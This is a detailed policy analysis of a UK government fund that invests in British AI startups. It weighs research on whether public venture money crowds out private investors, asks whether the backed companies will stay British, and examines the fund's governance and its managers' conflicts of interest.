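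Unnecessary share purchases cost taxpayers less than unnecessary grants, because taxpayers own the shares. The objection therefore applies mainly to the claim that the fund helps British AI. But if the only aim were to make money, the government could buy shares in thousands of listed companies with less risk and fewer staff.

### Lerner and Mazzucato

Josh Lerner, an economist at Harvard Business School, is probably the best-known critic of public venture programmes. His 2009 book *Boulevard of Broken Dreams* describes a series of failures, including a Malaysian biotechnology park that attracted few companies. Lerner blames many of these failures on officials who did not understand the market, or on interest groups that captured the money. He still sees a role for government, and one of the book's main recommendations is that governments should require matching money from private investors,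 whose willingness to invest is a test of quality.

The Sovereign AI Fund mostly follows this advice, which should protect it from buying shares that nobody else wants. But the advice makes the other problem worse, because a company that has already attracted plenty of private money needs government money less.

Mariana Mazzucato's case for the state as an early investor counters this objection. Her most famous example is the iPhone, which relies on the internet, satellite positioning and other technologies that governments helped to fund. On this view, asking whether public money fills a gap in an existing market is too narrow, because public money can create the market.

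Mazzucato's argument works best when the state invests first. It would have supported buying shares in Fractile when the company had only an idea for a chip, but it gives much less support to the purchase in November 2026, when private investors were already filling a very large funding round. The unit's grants for shared datasets fit the argument better than most of its share purchases do.

### Government venture capital in other countries

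The largest study of the question, *The Effects of Government-Sponsored Venture Capital* (2010), covers 21,852 companies in 25 countries that first received venture capital between 2000 and 2008. Brander, Du and Hellmann counted a company as a success if it listed on a stock exchange or another firm bought it, excluding sales they knew had brought in less than investors had paid. About 15.3% of companies with only private investors succeeded, compared with 18.9% of those with some money from government-backed funds.

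The result depended on how much of the money came from those funds.

| Share of venture capital from government-backed funds | Success rate compared with purely private funding |
|---|---|
| Less than one third | Better |
| One third to two thirds | About the same |
| More than two thirds, but not all | Worse |
| All | About the same |

Governments might have picked companies that would have succeeded anyway. To allow for this, Brander and colleagues used differences in the supply of government venture money between countries and years. A company that raises funds where and when more of this money is available is more likely to receive some of it, whatever the company's quality. The pattern remained when they did this, although they warned that the method cannot account for governments choosing to be more active in particular markets.

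The benefit of a minority stake like the Sovereign AI Fund's appeared only when the government supported a privately owned fund, as the British Business Bank does when it invests through firms such as SuperSeed. When the government owned the fund itself, a minority stake had no statistically significant effect. Brander and colleagues suggested that government-owned funds have aims besides profit, which can make it harder to work with private investors. The Sovereign AI Fund does have other aims. However, fewer than 30% of the companies with government-backed money had a government-owned investor, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

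The study also left out companies that had raised more than $1 billion, a rule that would exclude Ineffable Intelligence and Isomorphic Labs. It counted a sale to an American company as a success, but British ministers might not see it that way.

Brander, Du and Hellmann (2015) looked more directly at crowding out in the version they published five years later under the same title. Markets with more government-backed venture capital also had more venture-funded companies and more money per company. They concluded that government money "largely augments rather than displaces" private money. This is the best academic support for the unit's claim that it brings in private capital, though the pattern may partly reflect governments expanding their funds where private investment is already growing.

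They attribute the higher success rate of companies with both kinds of investor mostly to the extra money those companies received. A fund that supplies 2% of a round adds little money itself. To have a similar effect, it would need to persuade other investors to put in more than they had planned.

Canada is the standard example of crowding out. Cumming and MacIntosh (2006), in *Crowding out private equity*, studied venture funds sponsored by trade unions that offered investors tax breaks. A post on the University of Oxford Faculty of Law blogs (2016) reports that these funds displaced private venture capital in data up to 2001, and that a similar analysis with data up to 2011 gave much the same result. This is probably because savers who receive a tax break will accept a lower profit, so their funds can pay more for shares. Other investors then expect worse returns and invest less.

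Investment Executive reported that a trade association disputed the research, citing another study in which the labour-sponsored funds had outperformed institutional venture funds over ten years. High returns would weaken the claim that the funds were badly run, but a profitable fund can still push other investors out. In *Government Sponsored versus Private Venture Capital*, Brander, Egan and Hellmann (2008) also found signs of crowding out in Canada, though they called this evidence only "suggestive".

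The British fund is unlikely to have the same effect on the whole market. More than half of the Canadian companies in the international study had government-backed money, compared with about 5% of the American ones. If the Sovereign AI Fund spends £278 million on shares over four years, it will invest about £70 million a year, or just over 1% of the £6 billion that British AI startups raised in 2025. It also has no tax break that would let it outbid others.

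The fund could still displace private investors in individual rounds. If a startup wants £500 million and private investors have offered £600 million, any money it accepts from the government replaces money from one of them. How much this matters depends on what that investor does with the money instead. A London venture firm might put it into another British startup, in which case the fund has indirectly helped that company, but a Californian firm might well invest it in California.

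### Grants, prototypes and signals

Research on grants comes closer to showing cause and effect, because agencies often score applicants and fund those above a cut-off. A company that only just wins a grant is probably very similar to one that only just misses out, so if the narrow winners do much better afterwards, the grant is the most likely reason. Economists call this method regression discontinuity.

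Howell (2019) studied small companies that sought research grants from the US Department of Energy between 1995 and 2013. *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) reports that an early-stage grant roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital. An earlier draft, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014), reports that the chance rose from 10% to 19%. The effects were greatest for companies that were short of money.

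The department also offered a second, larger grant to companies that had won the first. Howell reported in NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy* that the second grant had almost no measurable effect. Almost 40% of the first-stage winners did not apply for it, and Howell found signs that these were the stronger companies.

Howell's results support small payments to young companies that cannot easily raise money elsewhere. On that basis, the Sovereign AI Fund would do more good by investing £1 million in each of ten new startups than by putting £10 million into a company already worth billions. But Howell studied grants to energy companies. A founder who sells shares to the government has less of the company left to offer the next investor, so buying shares may attract less private money than a grant of the same size.

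The unit also hopes that its backing will act as a signal to other investors. Howell's evidence suggests that American grants probably worked by paying for prototypes rather than by sending a signal. Santoleri and colleagues tested the idea more directly in a European grant scheme that gave some companies a mark of quality but no money, and found that the mark did not improve the companies' performance.

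British companies have given some evidence on the other side. In *Smart Grants Programme Final Impact Evaluation*, Barrett (2026) worked with the research firms Ipsos and Technopolis to assess Innovate UK's main grants for small companies. One founder said that winning had persuaded individual investors to put in more than £1 million, because "everybody knows how hard it is to get the Smart grant". Of the winners that later raised money, 74% said the grant was very important to raising it. But most of the ways companies said the grant had helped involved having something to show investors. One had raised £4.4 million after using its grant to build a working plant that extracted battery-grade lithium from water.

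If this applies to AI, the unit's supercomputer time and contracts may do more to attract investors than its share purchases. A startup can use the supercomputer time to train a better model, or a contract to test its product in a hospital. A government shareholding is evidence that officials liked the company, which is unlikely to add much when Sequoia is already leading the round.

### The £1.25 billion that followed £100 million of grants

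Sovereign AI cites grants from Innovate UK's Investor Partnerships programme as evidence for its signal. The unit claims that these grants "leveraged" the private money that followed, at £12.50 for every £1.

UKRI's *Investor partnerships* explains that a company can receive one of these grants only if an approved investor puts in at least as much as the grant, or at least twice as much if the work is close to the market. The investor also starts the process by describing the company's project and its own possible interest in investing. The programme therefore selects companies that investors already like, which would probably have raised a good deal of money without a grant.

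UKRI's more complete figures also give a lower ratio. Between 2017 and November 2025, Innovate UK awarded £168 million to 417 companies. They raised £448 million alongside the grants and another £1.36 billion later, so follow-on investment came to about £8 per £1 of grant. Sovereign AI may have used older figures or a narrower group of grants. It may also have counted some of the money that companies had to raise to qualify for a grant. UKRI's *Reflecting on a year of investment in innovation and growth* gave an earlier total of £1 billion in initial and follow-on investment combined, for £99 million of grants.

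But even an accurate ratio would not show that the grants caused the investment. Suppose companies that received £100 million in grants went on to raise £1.25 billion. If similar companies that narrowly missed out on grants raised £1.15 billion, the grants would have brought in an extra £100 million, or £1 for every £1 spent. If the companies that missed out had raised only £250 million, the grants would have brought in an extra £1 billion, or £10 for every £1 spent. In both cases, the government could truthfully report that funded companies raised £12.50 for every £1 of grants.

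The Smart Grants evaluation shows how much the apparent effect of public funding can shrink after accounting for what companies would have raised anyway. Companies that won these grants went on to raise £3.6 billion, about £12 for every £1 of public money, almost exactly the ratio the unit quotes. Barrett then estimated how much of this depended on the grants.

| What is counted | Amount | Per £1 of public money |
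|---|---|---|
| Everything the winners raised after their grants | £3.6bn | About £12 |
| Extra investment caused by the grants, all winners | £298m–£358m | £1.00–£1.20 |
| Extra investment caused by the grants, 2019–20 winners only | £272m–£312m | £4.24–£4.86 |

More than 90% of the £3.6 billion would therefore have arrived anyway. The bottom row is more encouraging, because it covers companies that have had about five years to raise money. Their extra investment is nearly as large as the total for all the winners, which suggests either that most of the benefit takes years to appear or that the estimates are imprecise.

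Ipsos' *Smart Grants Programme Evaluation* (2026) compared the winners with all rejected applicants and found that the grants seemed to raise total investment by 15.3%. This was not a fair test, because the rejected companies had attracted less investment even before they applied. When the winners were compared with rejected applicants that had scored above 70 out of 100, the increase was 12.5%. The most careful methods gave an estimate of 8.3% to 10%.

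If the same proportion of the unit's £1.25 billion was additional, the £100 million of grants brought in £104 million to £125 million of extra private investment. This is a rough guide, because Investor Partnerships works differently from Smart Grants. An evaluation using similar methods found a much larger effect for another Innovate UK programme, the Biomedical Catalyst, at £4.99 to £6.36 of extra private investment per £1. Public grants appear to attract private money in Britain, but considerably less than the unit's figure implies.

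Some of the Smart Grants companies also complained that private investors were avoiding hardware and preferred AI, which is a reason to expect less from public investment in AI. A British startup designing chips or building an automated laboratory may therefore need the government's money more than one writing AI software.

### The Future Fund and other British schemes

The UK government has already invested in far more startups than the Sovereign AI Fund is likely to. Its Future Fund opened in May 2020, when the pandemic made it hard for young companies to raise money, and closed to applicants in January 2021. It lent each company between £125,000 and £5 million, as long as private investors put in at least as much, and the loans could turn into shares. In total, it lent £1.14 billion to 1,190 companies (British Business Bank, 2022).

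The British Business Bank's *Future Fund was critical for business survival finds independent assessment* summarises a later evaluation. In a survey, 70% of the companies said they would have closed within one to three years without the money. By June 2025, more than two thirds had raised further private capital. Their fundraising grew faster than that of other small companies between 2021 and 2023, but most of the difference had gone by 2024.

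Companies have a reason to praise a scheme that gave them money, but their answers are still some evidence. In the Smart Grants survey, 35% of winners said they would have abandoned their projects without a grant, which is close to the roughly 40% of rejected applicants who did abandon theirs. A well-matched comparison group would provide better evidence. Small companies in general are a poor match for those in the Future Fund, which had all persuaded private investors to put in at least as much as the government.

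The Future Fund's failure rate is hard to work out from the published figures. In June 2025 the fund owned shares in 667 companies, or 56% of the 1,192 investments the British Business Bank counted after two companies split. The other 44% include both companies that collapsed and companies whose buyers paid the government in cash. More than four years after the last applications, the bank still considered it too early to judge the scheme's return. The Sovereign AI Fund is unlikely to have a meaningful return to report before the early 2030s.

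The Future Fund also had a stronger claim to have provided money that private investors would not have, because it invested during a crisis, when many of them were holding back. The Sovereign AI Fund is investing in a boom, which makes it more likely that someone else would have bought the same shares. In the international study, majority government funding did worse than private funding only in years when venture capital was plentiful. The Sovereign AI Fund rarely supplies most of a round, so it should avoid that problem.

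The British Business Bank's other programmes provide limited evidence on this objection. Its programme for funds that lend to small businesses has been independently evaluated, and the bank reports that half of the funds would not have found other capital without it, so up to half might have. Lenders also earn a fixed rate of interest and need most of their borrowers to survive, so the result is weak evidence about a venture fund, which depends on a few large successes.

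### What would settle the question

Researchers could test this objection by comparing companies the unit supported with companies it narrowly rejected. They would find this difficult for share purchases, because the fund runs no scored competition and will make few investments. They would need roughly 240 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect like the one Howell found, a rise from 10% to 19%. James Wise, the unit's chair, expected the fund to invest in 40 to 50 companies. One company selling for £20 billion could also distort any average.

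Records of individual deals would be more useful. Before it signs, the fund could record how much other investors have promised, whether the company is turning money away, and what the company would do without the government. Afterwards, it could record which investors joined because of its involvement. If a round was already full when the fund arrived, private investors would almost certainly have provided the money anyway. The fund would have a much stronger case if a startup had £6 million of the £10 million it needed and had been looking for the rest for months. The fund could publish a summary of these records without revealing any company's finances.

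The effect of supercomputer time is easier to test, because the unit had over 200 applications by June 2026 and could follow the companies it rejected. The separate open call for time on AIRR is even better suited to research, because its draw is partly random and some companies won or lost only by chance. If those winners raise more money than those losers over the next few years, the computing time is probably the reason.

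The unit could also compare companies that receive support early with those that receive it later, as Ipsos did for Smart Grants. All these methods work best if the unit decides in advance what to record, since a startup turned away in 2026 has little reason to answer a survey in 2031. The government has planned ahead in this way before, in BEIS's *Scoping Pilot and Impact Evaluations of the New Innovation Finance Products* (2017), which proposed ways to evaluate a new set of loans and equity investments for innovative companies.

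Sovereign AI's essays on its strategy and its offer to founders do not include an evaluation plan. The government may well have one, since the Treasury expects departments to plan how they will evaluate major spending. If so, the most important details are which companies the unit will use for comparison and whether it is already collecting data on them.

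## The objection that backed companies need not stay British

The fund's money may help a startup grow faster, but Britain may lose much of the benefit if the company then moves to California or is bought by an American company. At the launch, the UK government promised that early backing would keep "expertise, decision making and economic value at home". With a stake of only a few per cent, the government has little power to ensure that a company stays British.

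Changing a British company's articles of association, its basic rules, takes 75% of the votes. A single shareholder therefore needs more than 25% to be sure of blocking a change. The fund's usual maximum of £10 million buys that much only if the company is worth less than £40 million. A stake that size in Fractile would cost more than £1.25 billion, two and a half times the £500 million the unit launched with.

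Even a 25% stake might not stop a sale. Investors in startups usually sign a "drag-along" clause, which requires all shareholders to sell if an agreed majority accepts an offer for the company. A fund that invests on market terms would normally sign it too. The board can generally move the research team abroad without a shareholder vote.

If a backed company were sold, the fund would receive its share of the sale price. Google reportedly paid about £400 million for DeepMind in 2014. A 3.2% government stake would have brought in about £12.8 million, but the government would have had no share in anything DeepMind did afterwards.

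### How many of the first companies were American-owned

*Who owns the future?*, a July article for the New Statesman by Tom Darling (2026), draws on the government's responses to freedom of information requests about the fund from Darling's organisation, The New Contract. The organisation reported that more than one in three of the companies backed were US-owned, and that the government had attached no conditions that would stop companies from moving abroad or selling to a large technology company.

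The unit had announced support for nine companies by then. EMEA Finance listed them later that month as three share purchases and six allocations of supercomputer time, the same totals Narayan had given Parliament in June. "More than a third" therefore presumably means four of the nine, since five would be more than half.

Darling's article did not name the four companies. Isomorphic Labs, part of Alphabet's group, is almost certainly one, and Odyssey is probably another. If Callosum and Ineffable Intelligence have British parent companies, as seems probable, the fund had bought shares in only one of the four, and the other three had received computing time. At the average of about 500,000 GPU hours each, that time was worth roughly £2 million to £5 million in total, so less public money was involved than "more than one in three" might suggest.

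"US-owned" can also describe two different kinds of company. Isomorphic is part of one of the largest companies in America. But many startups have an American parent only because American investors prefer to buy shares in a company registered in Delaware. The founders create a Delaware company and make their British business its subsidiary, while they and most of their staff stay in London. The unit's offer to pay the legal fees for a "flip" to a British parent is aimed at these startups.

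A British parent does not guarantee British owners either. Suppose a company starts with only British shareholders and sells 20% of itself to American investors in each of four rounds. The original owners' share falls to 0.8⁴, or about 41%, and Americans own the other 59%, even though the company has not moved or changed its registration. American venture firms have led several of the rounds the fund joined, so some of its companies are probably moving toward majority American ownership.

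The finding is now out of date because the fund has announced share purchases in six more companies. If none of those has an American parent, the proportion has fallen to four of 15, or 27%.

### Isomorphic Labs

According to Bloomberg, Isomorphic was formed out of Google DeepMind in 2021 to turn AlphaFold, DeepMind's model for predicting protein shapes, into a business. Alphabet took part in the $2.1 billion round that the fund joined in May 2026. The outside investors' total stake is undisclosed, but Alphabet probably still controls the company.

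Isomorphic has its headquarters in London and offices in Switzerland and Massachusetts. Sovereign AI bought shares in the company and offered it supercomputer time and help with visas. The announcement described Isomorphic as "built and anchored in the UK" (Sovereign AI, 2026) but did not mention its owner, Alphabet. Press coverage did, including The Stack's *UK government's "pre-seed to growth" fund invests in Google-owned AI lab*.

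The investment is hard to reconcile with the government's statement a month earlier that it was creating the unit partly to reduce Britain's reliance on "a small number of foreign tech giants". Alphabet is one of the largest. If the fund paid £10 million, it supplied about 0.6% of the round, which would give it no say over where Isomorphic does its research or who can use the results.

DeepMind's history supports the government's side, because Britain has gained skilled jobs and new businesses from the company even though it is foreign-owned. Google has owned it for 12 years, and DeepMind still has its headquarters in London. Former DeepMind researchers have started British companies, including Ineffable Intelligence and Cursive, both of which the unit now supports.

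But most of the profits go to Alphabet's shareholders, and an American parent has to obey American law. Darling gives the example of US export controls that briefly cut off users around the world from Anthropic's most capable models. If the US placed similar controls on AI for designing drugs, a London laboratory with an American parent could find it harder to supply the NHS than an independent British one.

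### Odyssey

Backing Odyssey, which builds world models, cost the government less. The company received supercomputer time, and the fund had not announced any purchase of its shares by early December. The government called its founders, Oliver Cameron and Jeff Hawke, British AI researchers and said the company had a "significant UK team and research presence alongside its California operations". It did not say where Odyssey's parent company was registered or how many of its researchers worked in each country.

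Sovereign AI required applicants for computing time to show "substantive AI research and development activity" in Britain. Odyssey could meet this rule with a research team in London, whoever owned the company and wherever its chief executive lived. Companies must meet the rule when they ask for support, but it does not require them to keep the research in Britain afterwards.

This matters for computing because the trained model is a set of files, which the company can copy from the supercomputer in Bristol to California in hours. Britain keeps whatever its researchers learned from the project, and the fund can offer to buy shares later if it likes the result. That may be a reasonable return on about £1 million of computing time if Odyssey's British team does most of the work, but if that team is small, the government has mainly paid for an American company's research.

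### What ministers mean by "sovereign"

The government can reply that it never promised British ownership. At the launch, the unit's chair, James Wise, described its task as backing "the AI companies in Britain" that it considers national priorities, as Tech.eu reported. Taken literally, that phrase includes a foreign company's laboratory in London.

Ministers have not been consistent about how much power they want over these companies. In the January letter, Leong wanted Britain to be able to access, influence and sometimes control critical AI. In the June Lords exchange, the minister spoke of "capability, access and influence" but not control. The US International Trade Administration, which tells American exporters how to take part in the unit's grants programme, quotes the British government as saying that sovereign AI is "about leverage, not control". Yet in its May essay, Sovereign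 AI listed "strategic control" among the things Britain needed for its AI companies to become global leaders.

Access, influence and control are different powers. In Fractile's case, access would mean British data centres could buy its chips. Influence would mean the company listened to British officials, perhaps because it depended on British engineers or contracts. Control would mean the government could stop the company from moving its design team or refusing to supply Britain. A small shareholding might help a little with access and influence, but it provides no control.

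In December 2025, a House of Commons committee asked for a definition of sovereign AI capability, an assessment of how much Britain had and a way to measure it. Kendall replied that the term meant ensuring that Britain "has what it needs to become a global leader in AI" and listed several spending programmes, but did not offer a measure. Under a definition this broad, ministers could count almost any successful AI company with a British office as a gain for sovereignty.

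### Incentives instead of conditions

Sovereign AI's *Frequently asked questions* covers whether a company needs a British headquarters, what happens if it relocates and whether the fund attaches conditions to keep it in the country. Other accounts agree that companies are free to leave. Travers Smith described the fund's approach as "incentives, not mandates" and thought this was probably right, because compulsion "rarely produces the best companies".

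A good argument for this view is that a founder with several offers will tend to refuse the one that limits where the company can go. The founders most willing to accept such a limit may be those with no other offers, so a fund that required it could end up with companies that stayed in Britain but never became important.

The unit does check a company's ties to Britain before refunding visa costs if it holds no shares in that company. The Sovereign AI Fund lists the company's "stated intentions", which are not binding, among the things it considers, but does not list the shareholders' nationality.

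Most of the unit's other support is tied to work in Britain. Visa refunds are for research jobs in Britain, and a company registered in Britain must lead any project that receives a grant from the Sovereign AI Fund and carry out the work there. But when the unit buys shares in a company, the company can spend the money abroad, for example on an office in San Francisco.

The incentives also come too early. Free computing and visa refunds matter most to a young company, which has little reason to leave yet. By the time it is worth billions and an American buyer makes an offer, £106,000 of visa costs is irrelevant. When a peer asked in the Lords how the government would keep companies at that stage, the minister cited the foreign investment already coming into Britain as proof of the country's appeal. This suggests that ministers do not see foreign ownership as a problem in itself.

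### Stronger tools and what they cost

The government could use several legal tools to keep a company in Britain, and most would make the company less attractive to other investors.

| Tool | How it works | Main cost to the company | Known use with the fund's companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relocation clause | The company promises to keep its headquarters or research in Britain for a set period | It cannot follow customers or staff abroad | None, according to Darling's finding on the first nine |
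| Repayment terms | The company pays money back if it leaves | A large bill, possibly when cash is short | None known for share purchases |
| Board seat | A director appointed by the fund votes on major decisions | Some loss of independence | None announced |
| Golden share | A special share gives the government a veto over a sale or move | A lower price when the owners sell | None announced |
| National Security and Investment Act 2021 | Ministers review a takeover and can block it | Delay and uncertainty | Applies by law, whether or not the fund owns shares |

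Israel has long attached repayment terms to its research grants. A company that transfers technology abroad after developing it with public money may have to repay up to six times the grant, or £6 million on a £1 million grant. A struggling startup that wanted to merge with an American competitor might be unable to pay that. A buyer planning to spend £500 million would hardly notice it, so the rule is least effective for the companies that the government would be keenest to keep.

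A board seat would mostly give the fund information. A startup's board might have five or seven members, so one director could easily lose a vote. British company law also requires directors to promote the success of the company for its shareholders as a whole, so a director who opposed an excellent offer only because ministers wanted the company to stay British could breach that duty. But the director would hear about a possible sale early enough for the government to look for another investor.

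A **golden share** is much stronger. The British government has kept one in each of the defence manufacturers BAE Systems and Rolls-Royce since privatising them, mainly to limit foreign control. The US government obtained one in 2025 when it allowed Japan's Nippon Steel to buy U.S. Steel, and can use it to stop U.S. Steel from moving its headquarters out of Pittsburgh.

The veto would lower the value of all of a startup's shares. Suppose an American company offered £500 million for the startup and the best British offer was £350 million. If the government vetoed the American sale, the shareholders would lose £150 million. If investors thought there was a 20% chance of this when they bought their shares, the expected loss would be £30 million, or 6% of the higher price. They would probably offer about 6% less for the shares, and the founders would have to give up more of the company to raise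 the same amount.

A golden share or a relocation clause would also make it harder for the fund to claim to invest on market terms, because a private investor would not ask for either. The fund could avoid this problem by paying separately for a company's promise to stay. For instance, it could buy shares at the market price and also offer a £1 million grant, repayable if the company moved its research abroad within seven years. The grant would have to meet the subsidy rules, but the public could see how much the government was paying to keep the company in Britain.

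### The National Security and Investment Act

The Act gives ministers more power over a sale than any stake the fund is likely to buy. They can examine a deal that gives someone control of a company, or of important assets such as chip designs, and can attach conditions, block it or undo it. When the Act came into force in 2022, it listed 17 sensitive fields, including AI and computing hardware. A buyer of shares in a company in one of those fields needs approval before its stake rises above 25%, and again at higher levels. A deal completed without approval has no legal effect.

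The original rules on AI covered only systems that identify people, objects or events, and those used in advanced robotics or cyber security. An American company that wanted to buy Agon or Fractile would therefore probably have to notify ministers. The purchase of a company that designs drugs might fall outside the mandatory rules, although ministers could still choose to examine it.

A review is a small burden for most companies. It has no fee, and the first stage takes up to 30 working days. A full investigation can add several months, during which a nervous buyer may withdraw.

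But ministers can use the Act only to protect national security, not to save jobs or tax revenue or to keep a promising company in British hands. Most of the deals they have blocked involved buyers with links to China or Russia. In 2022, for example, they ordered Chinese-owned Nexperia to sell most of its stake in Newport Wafer Fab, a large chip factory in Wales. The fund's critics worry mainly about American buyers, whose government is Britain's closest security ally.

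The Act also does little to stop a company from moving abroad gradually. If a company keeps the same owners but hires its next 200 engineers in California, ministers have no acquisition to review. They might be able to intervene if the company placed its British business under a new American parent, since that can count as a change of control.

### Where the companies are in several years

The government could settle part of this dispute now by publishing the fund's standard conditions, without revealing what it paid for any shares. If the contracts require companies to stay in Britain, Darling's account is wrong or out of date. Otherwise, the remaining question is whether the incentives are enough to keep them there.

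That will take longer to answer. Narayan told Parliament that ministers would judge the fund partly on "growing and anchoring" companies in Britain, but did not define "anchoring". DeepMind shows why the definition matters, since it would pass a test based on where its researchers work and fail one based on who owns it. Ministers could avoid choosing the more flattering test later by recording the same facts about every supported company each year:

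- where its parent company is registered
- who owns more than 25% of it
- how many of its research staff work in Britain
- which company in the group owns its patents and models.

Outsiders can already check some of this in a free public register, where British companies normally have to name anyone who owns more than 25% of them. An American parent should therefore appear there. It is harder to find out how many researchers a startup employs in each country.

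The results would also need to be compared with those of similar startups that the unit did not support. If 12 of the unit's first 15 companies were still based in Britain in 2031, but so were 80% of the similar startups, the unit would have made no difference to where companies settle. The most informative cases will be companies that receive a serious foreign offer, because those that fail or stay small have little opportunity to leave.

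## The objection that speed weakens accountability

When a government department gives money to businesses, it normally announces the scheme, lets anyone apply, scores applications against published criteria and records its reasons. Venture investors hear about companies from people they know, decide in private and tell outsiders very little. The Sovereign AI Fund uses public money to buy shares the way venture investors do. At the launch, Kendall repeated Wise's boast that the team had done in weeks what some funds would be proud to do in a year. 150sec complained that the government had said little about how it chose companies, and had therefore offered little accountability.

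The fund's senior staff come from the small group of investors who already own shares in Britain's most promising AI companies. If they choose companies without a competition and keep the price secret, outsiders cannot tell a good investment from a favour to former colleagues. This can cause harm even when everyone is honest, because an investor may sincerely believe that a former colleague's company is the best one.

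The government can reply that it was hiring partly for these ties. Sovereign AI's advertisement for a managing partner asked for a "strong network" and significant experience in investment firms, AI laboratories or startups. Lerner blamed many failed public venture programmes on officials who did not understand the market, and someone with no conflicts of interest would probably lack that understanding too. The dispute is therefore over how well the government manages the conflicts, and whether anyone outside can check.

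### The ordinary controls on public spending

Each department has an accounting officer, its most senior official, who is personally answerable to Parliament for its spending. *Managing Public Money*, the Treasury's rulebook, requires spending to be lawful, stay within the limits Parliament has approved, meet the standards of conduct expected of public bodies, be practical and offer value for money. If a minister insists on spending that fails any of these requirements, the accounting officer can demand a written order, called a ministerial direction, which the government normally publishes. The business department's top official asked for one in 2020, before the government bought its stake in OneWeb.

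The National Audit Office (NAO), which is independent of ministers, audits departments' accounts and investigates whether programmes were worth their cost. The Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs, uses the NAO's findings to question accounting officers and then follows up. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026) summarises one such exchange, in which DSIT's top official updated the committee on six recommendations about AI in government. Most deadlines had slipped from early 2026 to the autumn or later.

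All of these controls cover the fund. BTI, the government company that buys the shares, is a public body, and DSIT expected such bodies to have an independent board and normally their own accounting officer. But most of the controls either apply to large programmes or take effect after the money has been spent. The table uses DSIT's limits from July 2026, which may have changed since the government broke up the department.

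| Control | What it covers | Likely effect on one £10m share purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury approval | Projects of £300m or more, and anything "novel, contentious, or repercussive" | None, unless the deal is unusual |
| Department's main investment committee | Grants above £40m, and other large or high-risk projects | Probably none |
| Procurement law | Goods, services and building works | None, because shares are not covered |
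| BTI's board | Monthly reports and exceptional cases | Usually a review afterwards |
| NAO | Yearly accounts, and value for money when it chooses to investigate | A review afterwards, possibly years later |
| Public Accounts Committee | Officials' handling of public money | Questions afterwards |

The Treasury probably examined the fund as a whole, since £500 million is well above the limit and a government venture fund is fairly novel. After that, BTI's board is the main check from outside the fund's own team on individual purchases. The board's job has become much bigger. In July, DSIT still gave BTI as an example of a small organisation receiving "minimal funding", though that month it also published plans for £60 million of capital spending that seem to relate to BTI. The description may be left over from an earlier year.

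### Who can approve or stop a deal

In May 2026 an MP or peer asked what role ministers, the department and the fund's chair would have in approving individual investments. Narayan described the investment committee, which takes nearly all the decisions, as "independent", but did not mention the fund's chair. The managing partner leads the search for deals and chairs the committee that approves them, so "independent" presumably means independent of ministers. Private venture firms often combine these roles, but government officials who want to spend money usually have to persuade someone outside their own team.

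The government has not named the committee's other members. Sovereign AI's website shows the four people on the investment team, including Wise, without indicating which of them vote.

Ministers have no published power to pick or veto a company, but they have other ways to influence the fund. They set its budget and how much risk it may take. The department controls BTI, and British company law generally lets those who control a company replace its directors. The managing partner is a civil servant, and civil servants normally carry out ministers' policies. A minister could therefore discourage a purchase without formally blocking it.

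The British Business Bank has better protection on paper. Its *Shareholder Relationship Framework Document* commits the Secretary of State to ensuring the bank's operational independence. A similar promise for the fund would also help ministers, who could point to it when a company they had not chosen collapsed.

### Suzanne Ashman's interests

Suzanne Ashman became managing partner in May 2026 after a decade in venture capital. She had been a general partner at LocalGlobe and Latitude, two groups of funds run by Phoenix Court, which first invested in CuspAI and OLIX in 2024. She is also the daughter-in-law of former prime minister Tony Blair. The Green MP Siân Berry asked what the government had done about possible conflicts of interest, including Ashman's earlier jobs and "personal connections" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

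Narayan replied on 22 May that Ashman had been the strongest of more than 60 candidates in a five-stage competition, and that ministers had taken no part. Narayan added that Ashman would stand aside from any decision that might involve a real or perceived conflict, under arrangements agreed with DSIT's permanent secretary. Sovereign AI's *Conflicts of Interest Declaration and Appointment Process of Suzanne Ashman* (2026) gave the same assurance but did not list any interests, so readers could not tell which companies the arrangements covered.

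The fund announced its investment in CuspAI in July and in OLIX in August. On 4 December, the news site The Nerve published *Tony Blair's daughter-in-law, who runs Britain's Sovereign AI fund, stands to profit* (Williamson, 2026), which described Ashman's private disclosures. The Nerve had asked DBIST in October whether she had investments in AI companies. DBIST refused on cost grounds, as a central government department can if finding the information would take more than about 24 hours of staff time. But it attached the disclosures to its refusal by mistake, and later asked The Nerve to delete them.

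Williamson reported that Ashman, the fund's managing partner, has carried interest, a share of the profits, in 17 investment vehicles set up by her former employers. Three of these relate to those employers' investments in CuspAI and OLIX. Ashman also invested her own money in another company that the fund has backed. If all three companies are among the fund's nine announced share purchases, she should have stood aside from a third of them.

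Suppose a venture fund owns 5% of a startup, and the government's backing adds £100 million to the startup's sale price. The fund receives an extra £5 million. If its managers take 20% of the profit as carried interest, they receive £1 million of that, and a former partner entitled to a tenth of their share receives £100,000. These percentages are invented, and the managers would get nothing if the fund as a whole made no profit.

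These interests are not evidence of wrongdoing. Partners who leave a venture firm often keep carried interest they have already earned, which is hard to sell. Phoenix Court made its first investments in both companies long before Ashman joined the government. The important question is whether she stood aside as promised, and the government has not published a record of who took the decisions on CuspAI and OLIX.

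The leaked statement is dated 10 November, about three months after the fund announced the OLIX investment. Narayan had told Parliament in May that the arrangements were already in place, so an earlier version of the statement presumably exists. If that version lists both companies, the department knew about the interests before the fund bought the shares.

Even if Ashman did stand aside, difficulties remain. The colleagues who decide in her place presumably report to her, and may know that she would profit from a particular company. OLIX and Fractile both design AI chips, so the fund's investment in Fractile could reduce the value of Ashman's interest in OLIX. A strict rule would keep her out of decisions about either company, but as managing partner she is responsible for the investment strategy in all the fund's main fields, including computing.

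### James Wise and Balderton

Unlike Ashman, Wise did not leave his venture firm. ITPro's *UK government targets 'sovereign AI' gains* reported at the launch that he would remain a partner at Balderton while chairing the fund, and London Tech Week's *James Wise* lists him in both roles. Balderton also invested in the Fractile round that the fund joined in November. Partners normally share in their firm's profits, so Wise may gain if Fractile does well. Sovereign AI appears not to have published a declaration of interests for him or said whether he took part in the Fractile decision.

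Wise's position also raises a problem with confidential information. A founder seeking government money may show the fund unpublished accounts, customer lists and technical results, which would be useful to any venture firm considering the same company or a rival. If Wise sees this material, Balderton could benefit even if he never votes on a deal. Other venture firms might hesitate to tell the fund about a promising startup. The problem would be much smaller if Wise worked only on strategy and never saw companies' papers, but Narayan does not discuss the chair's role.

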